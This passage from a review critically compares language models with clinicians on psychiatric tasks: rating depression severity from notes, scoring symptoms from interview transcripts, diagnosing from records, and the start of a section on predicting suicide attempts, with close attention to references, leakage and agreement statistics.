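and the difference is statistically significant. The researchers repeat this for each person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The procedure requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*, which replaces one human rating per item with the model's and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a set margin, by default a tenth. If psychiatrists' agreement were 0.78, their disagreement would be 0.22, and agreement in the mixed group could fall to about 0.76. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt.

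*Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with clinicians in Mannheim, using acted interviews. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) compared hundreds of versions of language-model raters with one another.

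| Condition | Li and colleagues | Lenz and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same material | Yes, identical notes | No, transcripts for models and videos for clinicians | No clinicians took part |
| Independent ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, between models |
| Reference that neither side made | No, the psychiatrists' own ratings | Yes, a panel of three experts | Yes, participants' questionnaires |
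| Clinicians typical of practice | Three psychiatrists, all coauthors | 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers | None |
| Margin fixed beforehand | No | No | No |

Only Li and colleagues used clinical notes. The other two studies used interview transcripts, which contain the patient's own words instead of a clinician's selection from them. The models in all three studies are older than those in use in December 2026, and the ones in Lin's study were also small.

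### Three psychiatrists and GPT-4o on 77 notes

Li and colleagues used psychiatrists' notes on patients with major depression. The raters scored each note on the Clinical Global Impression–Severity scale, a single number from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Clinical trials use the scale widely, but clinicians rarely record it in routine care.

Three psychiatrists practised rating 70 notes and discussed the ten on which any two ratings differed by at least two points. They then independently rated 77 new notes. GPT-4o and Llama-4 rated the same new notes using a prompt built from the psychiatrists' scoring guide. Li and colleagues had used the practice notes to improve the prompt, adding an instruction to prioritise the patient's current state. They did not adjust the prompt on the test notes, which avoids a weakness of several studies described earlier.

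They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a three-point one.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two psychiatrists | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and one psychiatrist, with or without worked examples | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4o and the psychiatrists' average, without examples | 0.85 |
| Llama-4 and one psychiatrist | 0.50 to 0.68 |
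| Llama-4 and the psychiatrists' average | 0.70 |

GPT-4o's 0.85 is agreement with the average of three psychiatrists, while the psychiatrist's 0.78 is agreement with one colleague, so the two figures don't show that GPT-4o did better than a psychiatrist. Averaging cancels out part of each psychiatrist's error, so anyone who rates reasonably well will agree more with the average than with a single psychiatrist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using the average may inflate kappa.

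The size of this effect can be estimated by imagining a fourth psychiatrist who is as consistent as the other three. Treat each rating as the severity that the note supports plus the rater's own error. If two psychiatrists' ratings correlate at r, the expected correlation between a fourth psychiatrist and the average of three others is

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3)

= 0.78 / √(2.56 / 3)

= 0.78 / 0.924

= 0.84

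GPT-4o's score of 0.85 is therefore about what a fourth psychiatrist would get. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.78 to 0.90, so it could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than that psychiatrist. Llama-4 probably scores lower than a psychiatrist would, since its interval is 0.55 to 0.80.

The calculation is approximate because it uses a formula for correlations, and the 0.78 is a kappa. It also assumes that the psychiatrists are equally consistent and that their errors are unrelated. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls when two sets of ratings differ in level or spread, and averages are less spread out than single ratings. This barely changes the answer (0.842 instead of 0.844) if the kappa weights grow with the square of the difference between ratings, but the approximation is rougher with other weights. Rounding the average to a whole number, as Li and colleagues did, would probably lower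 the expected figure a little.

A direct test would be better than this estimate, and the study already has the data for one. Its three psychiatrists and 77 notes meet the minimum that Calderon and colleagues set for their leave-one-out procedure.

The psychiatrists were coauthors who had trained together on the scale, so they may have agreed more than psychiatrists usually do. The scoring guide helped both them and GPT-4o, which might do worse without it.

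GPT-4o's score matched the rounded average for 46 of the 77 notes, was one point off for 30, and was at least two points too high for one. It overestimated severity in 22 notes and underestimated it in nine. Li and colleagues read these notes and found that overestimates often involved an inpatient, a mention of anxiety, or one or two striking findings in the mental state examination. Underestimates tended to occur when the examination was unremarkable and the symptoms appeared only in brief phrases such as "low at times".

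### Short notes and copied text

GPT-4o agreed less with the psychiatrists' average on short notes, with a kappa of 0.72 for notes below the median length of 1,007 words and 0.92 for the rest. The most likely explanation is that short notes give less evidence of severity. If so, psychiatrists should also agree less with one another on short notes, and it would be fairer to compare GPT-4o's agreement on those notes with theirs on the same notes. Li and colleagues suggest setting a minimum note length for automatic scoring or having a person review short notes.

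In the median note, 81.3% of the text was copied forward from earlier notes. In a quarter of the notes, the share exceeded 88.5%.

The amount of copied text made no clear difference to agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for notes with less of it and 0.81 for notes with more, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest the instruction to prioritise recent information may have helped. But with fewer than 40 notes in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

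This test also cannot detect the most worrying kind of error, in which old text misleads both GPT-4o and the psychiatrists. If a patient has improved but her new note still contains "tearful, hopeless, not eating" from the last one, both may rate her as severely depressed. Finding such errors requires a rating from someone who saw the patient that day, which Li and colleagues did not have. Their study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o can read the severity of depression from a note about as well as a psychiatrist can, but it does not show how accurately either judges the patient's actual condition.

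### Transcripts for the models, videos for the clinicians

Lenz and colleagues used videos of three interviews with psychiatrists, in which a trained actor improvised the part of a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. The clinicians watched the videos and rated 100 symptoms using a German assessment system. The main analysis classed each symptom as absent, present or not assessable from the interview. Three senior psychiatrists who train others in the system rated the videos separately and then agreed on reference ratings, which took about three hours per video.

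The 108 clinicians came from three hospitals and used the system in their daily work. About 71% were doctors still in postgraduate training, and the median experience in psychiatry was three years. They had the length of the video plus 15 minutes to finish, which is closer to ordinary practice than the panel's three hours. Ten language models read corrected transcripts instead of watching the video.

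The best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the panel on 72% of the items. The clinicians matched it on 68% on average, with individual results from 36% to 89%.

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 was as good as the clinicians, because Lenz and colleagues had only three interviews and had not defined an acceptable margin. They also chose GPT-5.1 after testing ten models on the same interviews, which they warn inflates its score. The ten models averaged 61% with the system's symptom definitions in the prompt and 63% without them, both below the clinicians' mean.

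Another advantage for GPT-5.1 was that its answers were the majority vote of three runs, while each clinician's score came from a single attempt. If the clinicians are also pooled, by taking their most common answer for each item, they make 69 errors on the 300 items (77% accuracy) and GPT-5.1 makes 84 (72%). This comparison favours the clinicians, since 39 to 53 of them rated each video, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the model is compared with a single clinician or a group.

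The two sides also made different errors.

| Panel's answer | Answer given | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |
| Present | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| Not assessable | Absent or present | 33 | 44 |
| All errors | | 84 | 69 |

Clinicians tended to give a definite answer when the panel thought the interview did not allow one. GPT-5.1 often did so too, but it also rated as "not assessable" 28 symptoms that the panel had judged absent. In a patient's record, a clinician's guess of "absent" may discourage a colleague from asking about the symptom again, while an unnecessary "not assessable" creates extra work.

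GPT-5.1 marked symptoms "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did, partly because it had no video. Nine of the 100 symptoms, including blunted affect, motor restlessness and mannerisms, depend on watching the patient. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 marked 63% of these items "not assessable", whereas that was never the clinicians' most common answer. In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine wrong. Without these items, its accuracy rose to 0.66 for schizophrenia, 0.81 for mania and 0.85 for depression. Even among the other 91 symptoms, it used "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did (19.4% against 11.4%).

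Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. Where two clinicians disagreed, picking one of their answers at random gave the right answer 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the interview. GPT-5.1 was right on 69% of the disputed items for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians were right on 63%, 68% and 59%. There were only three to nine such clinicians per interview, too few to show whether GPT-5.1 would settle disputes better than an experienced psychiatrist.

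A larger study of real patients found a similar weakness in rating observed symptoms. Chen, Horga and Escola (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini transcripts of interviews with 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia. They compared its output with same-day scores on the 24-symptom Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. In the main analysis of English transcripts, o3-mini was better at rating symptoms that patients described than those that interviewers observed.

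Agreement was also higher for semi-structured interviews about psychotic symptoms (0.73) than for open conversations (0.42). In the open conversations, o3-mini's average total was 28, below the true average of 38, probably because nobody had asked about many of the symptoms.

Chen and colleagues describe the 0.73 as approaching agreement between human raters, based on a single 1993 study that reported 0.70. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 1993 study did not specify which version of the agreement statistic it used, and Chen and colleagues used one that describes the reliability of an average of ratings. Converted to a single rating, 0.73 becomes about 0.57, close to the correlation of 0.58 that they also report. A second human rating of the same transcripts would show whether the system's agreement with a human rater approaches that between two human raters.

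Total scores can also look more accurate than the individual ratings behind them. In the semi-structured interviews, o3-mini underestimated anxiety and depression but overestimated disorganised thinking, and its average total was still close to the true one. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, a pilot study with transcripts of standardised patients, reports excellent agreement between ChatGPT and the reference on total Hamilton depression scores, but human experts did better on the individual items. ChatGPT repeatedly rated insomnia and physical symptoms too high and sometimes added up the total incorrectly.

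### Patients' own scores as the reference

A study of post-traumatic stress disorder comes closer to a fair comparison because people and models read the same transcripts, and neither produced the reference they were judged against. The study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of responders to the attack on the World Trade Center. The participants answered on-screen questions about their lives and the attack, and completed a questionnaire about their symptoms.

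Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 187 transcripts under the supervision of a licensed psychologist. They had practised on 70 others, learning the participant's true score after each one. Their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.44, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both models did significantly better than the students.

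The students' ratings of the transcripts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.96, but were only moderately related to what participants reported about themselves.

The result does not show that GPT-5 would do better than experienced clinicians, because the raters were students. Kaliosis and colleagues also included only their best-performing models in the comparison, and the questionnaire is only one account of a person's condition. However, after adjustment for the first questionnaire, GPT-5's ratings still had a small association with symptoms at the next visit, about a year later (partial correlation 0.13), so they seem to contain a little information that the questionnaire missed.

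### How far the result depends on the model and the prompt

A clinic using a language model must choose the model, word the request and decide how to score the answer. Lin tested how much these choices matter by combining 11 open models with five instructions, two versions of the transcript and several ways of answering and scoring. Each of the resulting 880 configurations rated 189 interviews in which adults talked to an animated interviewer. The participants had also completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where 10 or more is a positive screen.

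Lin then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source, using the 330 configurations that rated the eight symptoms separately and accounted for the model's uncertainty about each answer. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 8.1% came from differences between models in how they scored particular participants relative to others. Counting every component that involves the participants as information about them raises their share to only 31%.

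These percentages depend on which configurations the study includes, and Lin deliberately included a wide range, with some very small models and some awkward answer formats. But when he kept to one neutral instruction, one answer format and one version of the transcript, the choice of model still explained 3.0 times as much of the variation as the participants did.

Configurations that ranked participants well could still make opposite decisions about them. Among the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on whether 40% of the participants screened positive. Most of this came from some models giving higher scores than others across the board. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). Out of 100 people, of whom 30 screened positive on the questionnaire, the two would give these results:

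| Model | People flagged | Positive screens missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 1 |

The two models would give different decisions for at least 56 of the 100 people, even if both ranked everyone in the same order. *ADAPTS* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models tested on clinical interviews about depression and anxiety. The models ranked patients much as experts did, but their scores were systematically off. Adding explicit clinical conventions to the prompt brought the scores closer to the experts'.

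Some changes that should make no clinical difference had large effects in Lin's study. When he reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of participants flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions. A software update at a hospital could therefore change patients' scores even if their symptoms stayed the same.

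Larger and newer models may give more consistent results when the prompt changes. In the Johns Hopkins study, GPT-4o's scores with and without worked examples agreed at 0.89, higher than the agreement between any two psychiatrists. Both prompts used the same scoring guide, though, so this was a weak test of consistency. In the Mannheim study, adding symptom definitions raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72 but lowered that of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.66 to 0.53. More reasoning slightly improved GPT-5's estimates of post-traumatic stress, while Kaliosis and colleagues found no consistent benefit from telling models to think step by step.

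A model can also be perfectly consistent but still useless for the task. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, tested Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, on 100 conversations from a German crisis text line for young people. The sample had 25 conversations at each of four levels of risk. Four trained counsellors rated 16 risk factors in each conversation, and their majority vote served as the reference.

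Mixtral gave the same verdict on very high risk in all 30 repetitions when asked a plain question with randomness set to zero, but it identified only 6% of the very-high-risk conversations. Adding worked examples to the question raised this to 31%, which is still far too low for a crisis service. Thomas and colleagues report a corrected agreement of 0.75 between the counsellors and the version that found 6%. That figure is hard to interpret, because an ordinary kappa calculated from that version's sensitivity and specificity would be about 0.09.

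Mixtral did well on symptoms that were stated explicitly, such as hearing voices (balanced accuracy 0.97 when given worked examples). Its balanced accuracy for social withdrawal was only 0.62, although the counsellors agreed closely on that symptom. Its reasoning could also be contradictory. In one case it recorded that a person had confirmed a suicide plan but concluded that there was no explicit current suicidal ideation.

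Lin found that a fairly small amount of local data could partly fix the problem. Once 40 participants have completed the questionnaire, a clinic can adjust a model's cut-off until the share it flags among them matches the share who screened positive. When Lin did this for configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 among the 40, average accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between configurations fell from 40% to 20%. An accuracy of 75% is only modestly better than flagging nobody, which would have been right for about 70% of the participants.

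The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because moving a cut-off changes how many people a model flags, but not how it ranks them. When Lin made configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 select equal numbers of people, they still disagreed about 18% of all participants. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments, changing the model would change about 30% of the patients offered one. No clinicians rated these transcripts, so it is unknown whether two psychiatrists would have agreed more.

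The main results held in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory, where the choice of model explained 26.2% of the variation and differences between participants explained 13.0%. Corrections based on the first set of interviews did not always work in the second. When Lin subtracted each configuration's average error in the first set from its scores in the second, the median share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had screened positive. Cut-offs matched to the share of positive screens in the first set worked better, flagging 37%.

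## Comparing diagnoses

Researchers usually score a system's diagnoses against those the treating clinicians recorded, so a high score may only mean that the system found the clinician's diagnosis in the notes.

### How notes give the diagnosis away

An invented clinic note might read, "Known bipolar disorder, here for lithium review. Sleeping three hours, spending heavily, speech pressured. Impression: manic relapse." A program that searched for the word "bipolar" would diagnose this patient correctly while ignoring every symptom. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the input contains the answer, or something included only because of the answer.

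Clinical notes can reveal a diagnosis even after researchers delete the name of the disorder. "Manic relapse" implies bipolar disorder, and doctors prescribe lithium mostly for that condition. Codes, clinic names and text copied from older letters can also reveal the diagnosis. Even if researchers remove all of these, the notes may still reflect the diagnosis if the clinician had it in mind and asked mainly about the symptoms that fit it.

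To check for remaining leakage, researchers can train a simple word-counting classifier on the edited notes and see which words it relies on. If drug names rank highest, the notes still reveal the diagnosis. Researchers can also give a classifier only the symptoms, as Verhees and colleagues did in the Dresden study described earlier, when they predicted discharge diagnoses from 12 yes-or-no answers about symptoms. Some leakage is possible even there, because the language model that supplied the answers had read whole admission notes, which may have named earlier diagnoses.

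Researchers can also use only records from before the diagnosis. *Identifying prior signals of bipolar disorder using primary care electronic health records*, a British study of coded records, used the date of each patient's first bipolar code in primary care or hospital data as the cut-off. In a study of clinical notes, that date can be too late, because a clinician may have written "?bipolar" months before anyone entered a code. The cut-off should come before the first mention in the text. Using only these earlier records also changes the task, because the system has to predict a diagnosis that nobody has made yet, and some patients may not yet have had a manic episode.

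Neither method makes the recorded diagnosis more accurate, because somebody has to assess the patient again to do that. Researchers often use the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), in which a trained interviewer works through the criteria in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The interviewer should not know the recorded diagnosis or the system's answer, although patients may mention what other doctors have told them.

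### How often two clinicians agree

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested how reliably clinicians could apply the new criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes how 279 clinicians at 11 centres assessed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients had two interviews, between four hours and two weeks apart, each with a different clinician who did not know any previous diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a checklist of the criteria.

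*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the kappas in the middle column of this table. The last column is an estimate of the highest kappa that a perfect system could be expected to reach when scored against one of these clinicians.

| Disorder in adults | Kappa between two clinicians (95% interval) | Ceiling for a perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.88 |
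| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.82 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.68 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 (0.27 to 0.54) | 0.63 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.53 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 0.45 |

The estimate assumes that the two clinicians are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. If each clinician's diagnosis correlates with the truth at r, their diagnoses correlate with each other at r × r. For depression, agreement between two clinicians is 0.28, so r is √0.28, or 0.53. Even a system that was always right would agree with a clinician no better than 0.53.

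A kappa of 0.28 means that if two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of patients, the second confirms only about half of the first one's diagnoses. The criteria for depression had not changed, so new criteria can't explain the low agreement. *Part II* points to patients with several disorders. One clinician may diagnose depression, an anxiety disorder, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. Agreement also varied by centre. For bipolar I disorder, the pooled kappa was 0.56, but it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

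These ceilings apply to a system that assesses the patient independently. A system that reads the clinician's own note can reasonably agree more with that clinician's diagnosis, because it has the account the patient gave the clinician, and patients may give a different account on another day. The recorded diagnosis may also reflect years of contact instead of one interview. Still, a kappa of 0.90 with recorded diagnoses of depression would more likely reflect leakage than diagnostic skill.

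Structured interviews are not perfectly reliable either. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, interviewers repeated a standardised interview after about nine days, and agreement between the two interviews ranged from excellent to poor depending on the disorder. But interviews may find disorders that clinicians miss. In *Navigating young minds*, a Greek study of children and adolescents, a structured interview identified every disorder more often than clinicians did.

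### Bipolar disorder checked by interview

In *Validation of Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Bipolar Disorder Cases and Controls*, Castro and colleagues (2015) tested an algorithm against new interviews. They selected 52,235 patients from a Boston hospital group's records who had at least one code for bipolar or manic disorder. Three psychiatrists read the notes of 209 of these patients and judged that 132 (63%) had bipolar disorder, so a single code was not a reliable sign of the disorder.

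The psychiatrists also picked out 401 terms that counted for or against the diagnosis, such as "increasing racing thoughts". Software searched the notes for these terms, and a statistical procedure kept the few features that best reproduced the psychiatrists' judgements. These were some of the weights in the final model for a single note:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Bipolar code at the visit | +1.46 |
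| Note describes a medication visit | +0.80 |
| Mood stabiliser prescribed at the visit | +0.44 |
| Text mentions a history of bipolar disorder | +0.40 |
| Text mentions a diagnosis of bipolar disorder | +0.26 |
| Text mentions schizoaffective disorder | −0.75 |
| Text mentions depression | −2.38 |

None of the features the procedure kept is a symptom of mania. The model adds the weights to a baseline of −1.14 and converts the total, x, to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). A note with a bipolar code, a mood stabiliser and both mentions of bipolar disorder gets 81%, while a note with none of the features gets 24%. The algorithm therefore mainly collects evidence that clinicians had already made the diagnosis.

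That can still be useful if the diagnoses are right, and the interviews tested whether they were. Clinicians with doctorates used the SCID to interview 190 people without knowing how the algorithm had classified them. To help keep the interviewers blind, Castro and colleagues included 27 people who reported a previous diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression. Of the 47 patients the text-based algorithm selected, 40 had bipolar disorder, a positive predictive value of 0.85 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.93).

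They also tested three rules that used only coded data. The strictest required at least three bipolar diagnoses and either treatment with lithium or valproate or visits to a specialist bipolar clinic. Its positive predictive value was 0.79, compared with 0.62 and 0.50 for the two looser rules. But this comparison favoured the text-based algorithm, because patients were assigned to it first and each rule was scored only on those left over. When the researchers scored each method on everyone who met its criteria, the text-based algorithm reached 0.86, the strictest rule 0.84 and the next one 0.80, so reading the notes added very little to a careful use of codes.

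Castro and colleagues call their result particularly notable given the kappa of 0.56 for bipolar I disorder in the field trials. However, kappa and positive predictive value are different measures. If two clinicians each diagnose a share P of patients and agree with kappa κ, the second confirms this share of the first one's diagnoses:

P + κ(1 − P)

If P is 0.63, as in the psychiatrists' review, and κ is 0.56, the result is 0.84. So an ordinary second clinician might have done about as well as the algorithm in this group. This estimate is rough because the kappa comes from different patients and covers only bipolar I disorder.

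The study can't show how many people with bipolar disorder the algorithm missed, because all the candidates already had a bipolar code and the algorithm required at least two such codes. None of the 20 control patients had bipolar disorder at interview, but they were easy to classify because their records showed no psychiatric diagnosis or medication. The study also didn't compare the algorithm with clinicians, since the reference diagnoses came from the interviewers and nobody diagnosed the same patients from their notes.

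A follow-up study, *Genetic validation of bipolar disorder identified by automated phenotyping* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used genetics as a check that doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis of these patients. It compared patients selected by each method with bipolar patients from conventional studies. The genetic correlation, which measures how far two groups share inherited influences, was 0.66 (standard error 0.16) for the text-based algorithm and 1.00 (standard error 0.29) for the strictest coded rule. The standard errors are too large to tell which was better. The results support using these groups for genetic research, but they don't establish whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right.

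### Codes and written diagnoses

Codes are a much cheaper reference than interviews, and for some disorders they are fairly accurate. *Penetrance and Pleiotropy of Polygenic Risk Scores* compared codes with SCID diagnoses for 9,378 American veterans with schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder. Of these veterans, 95.6% had at least two codes for the correct disorder. But 29% of those with schizophrenia also had two or more codes for bipolar disorder, and 34% of those with bipolar disorder had several codes for schizophrenia.

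When the researchers assigned each patient the prevailing diagnosis in their codes, they misclassified 2.8% of patients with schizophrenia and 9.3% of those with bipolar disorder. The misclassified bipolar patients were more likely to be of African ancestry (odds ratio 2.24). A system that perfectly reproduced the prevailing diagnoses would repeat these errors, including the difference by ancestry.

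*Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) measured a more clerical skill, assigning codes to written diagnoses. The study started with 145,513 diagnostic descriptions that health professionals at a Madrid hospital group had written in Spanish. A panel of experts assigned 79,048 of them to one or more of 85 categories, most of which were codes from the International Classification of Diseases. The panel's coding of the text was the reference, rather than any code already in the patient's record.

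The researchers trained their systems on 70% of the labelled descriptions, used 15% to choose settings and tested them on the rest. They compared word counts with several language models, trying 30,350 configurations in all.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts and a small neural network | 0.844 | 0.771 |
| Medical version of Llama 3 with a separate classifier | 0.838 | 0.749 |
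| Multilingual model e5_large with a separate classifier | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| e5_large after fine-tuning | 0.866 | 0.804 |

Ortega and colleagues interpret the language models' advantage as evidence that psychiatric diagnoses often rely on implicit cues, such as "feeling empty". The small gap in micro-F1 suggests instead that most of the descriptions contain words that more or less name the disorder. The researchers also made the task easier by replacing abbreviated codes in the text with the disorders' full names. If a clinician had written "F20", the system would receive "schizophrenia" and have to output F20.

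That would be an extreme case of leakage in a test of diagnosis, but it is sensible for automatic coding, which aims to turn what the clinician wrote into a standard form. Fine-tuning helped more with rare codes, as the rise in macro-F1 shows. The best model still never correctly assigned four of the categories, including depression with psychotic symptoms, which had 55 examples.

The study did not compare the systems with clinicians or report how closely panel members agreed. Knowing this would be especially useful because the categories overlap. The list includes both "depressive episode" and "depressive episode, unspecified", so two careful coders could easily choose differently.

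### Vignettes and interviews

*Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals* (Kim, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) compared models with clinicians on vignettes, which are short written cases whose writer decides which disorder each one describes. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, the study tested ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 on 51 vignettes of obsessive-compulsive disorder and 21 of other conditions. The models identified obsessive-compulsive disorder more accurately than mental health and medical professionals, doctoral students and clergy did.

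This is good evidence that the models recognise written descriptions of the disorder, including forms that professionals often miss, but weaker evidence that they can diagnose patients. Whoever writes a vignette has already selected the relevant facts, while a clinician has to find them by questioning a patient, who is often ashamed of their thoughts. The mix of cases was also unusual, since a program that always answered "obsessive-compulsive disorder" would be right on 71% of the 72 vignettes. Comparisons with people are rare. *The Applications of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, a scoping review, charts results from only three such comparisons, and the other two concern chatbots and treatment support.

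Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, used real people and a stronger reference. 555 adults talked about stressful experiences, how they coped and who supported them, and clinicians with master's degrees diagnosed them using the SCID. Five language models then read transcripts of the first conversations and answered yes or no for each disorder.

| Disorder | Share with the diagnosis | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
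|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 72% | 73% |
| Depression | 15% | 86% | 85% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 23% | 81% | 77% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 65% | 52% |

For anxiety, the best model was slightly less accurate than a program that always answered no, and for depression it was only about one percentage point more accurate. The models did pick up some information. Their Matthews correlation, which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no answers match, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But participants had not been asked about symptoms in the conversations, so a psychiatrist reading the transcripts might also have struggled. No clinician was tested on the transcripts, so the study compares the models with a fuller assessment rather than with a human reader.

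Zhu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases. The model wrote a short explanation before each answer, and the researchers counted words about symptoms, impaired functioning and protective circumstances such as coping well or having family support. For post-traumatic stress, explanations of missed cases contained an average of 6.3 symptom words, compared with 4.7 for correctly identified cases. For anxiety, explanations of missed cases contained more symptom words and more protective words. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often detected symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be functioning well.

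A simpler explanation for the symptom counts is that the method counted symptom words even when the model was ruling a symptom out. In one published example, the model's reason for a "no" included "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness", which contains three of the listed symptom words. This would also explain why, for all three specific disorders, higher counts went with fewer "yes" answers but had almost no relationship with the SCID diagnosis.

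The finding about protective circumstances is more plausible, but it doesn't necessarily reveal an error. Protective words also made a SCID diagnosis less likely, and the criteria for many disorders include distress or impaired functioning. The model may give good functioning too much weight. For depression, the standardised coefficient for protective words was −0.78 for the model's answers and −0.48 for the SCID diagnoses. Researchers could test this directly by adding a sentence about coping well to a transcript, leaving the symptoms unchanged, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

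### When a system could improve on the recorded diagnosis

"Diagnostic accuracy" refers to something different in each of these designs.

| Study | What a correct answer means | Did clinicians do the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | A patient with repeated bipolar codes has the disorder at interview | No |
| Verhees and colleagues (Dresden) | Symptoms from the admission note predict the discharge diagnosis | No |
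| Ortega and colleagues | The category matches an expert panel's coding of a written diagnosis | No |
| Kim and colleagues | The answer matches the disorder that a vignette describes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | An answer based on a conversation about stress matches a separate diagnostic interview | No |

Only the designs that judged diagnoses against a reference other than the recorded diagnosis could show that a system diagnoses better than the treating clinicians. If the recorded diagnosis is the reference, the clinicians automatically score 100%, and every disagreement counts as the system's mistake.

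Some disagreements between software and clinicians may be worth investigating. Patel, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Enriching Psychotic Disorder Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, found psychotic symptoms in South London notes even among patients whose recorded diagnosis was not a psychotic disorder. If a system diagnosed a psychotic disorder in one of these patients, it might have detected something the clinician missed. It might also have misread the note, or the symptom might belong to another condition. The recorded diagnosis alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

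New interviews could show whether the system or the clinicians made fewer errors, and researchers would need to interview only the patients on whom the two disagree. Suppose they disagree about whether 20 of 100 patients have bipolar disorder. The system scores 80% against the clinicians' recorded diagnoses, whoever is right. Interviewers who don't know either answer then assess those 20 patients, and agree with the system on 12 and the clinicians on eight. The system has therefore made four fewer errors than the clinicians. The other 80 patients can't change that difference, because the system and the clinicians made the same errors on them.

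A split of 12 to 8 in the disagreements could easily be due to chance, but a split of 120 to 80 probably would not be. To estimate how often each side is right overall, the researchers would also have to interview a random sample of the patients on whom the two sides agreed.

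## Clinicians and algorithms predicting later suicide attempts

Researchers can score clinicians' and algorithms' predictions against whether patients later attempt suicide, without treating either as the correct answer. But clinicians treat the patients they worry about, and that treatment can change the outcome used to score the predictions.

### Setting up the comparison

In a fair comparison, an emergency department clinician records the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within a stated period, such as 30 days. The clinician does this before the patient leaves and without seeing the algorithm's score. A probability over a stated period is better than a label such as "moderate risk", because two clinicians may use the label for different levels of risk or different periods. The algorithm should use only data that were in the record when the clinician made the estimate, so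 it should not have a visit code added two days later.

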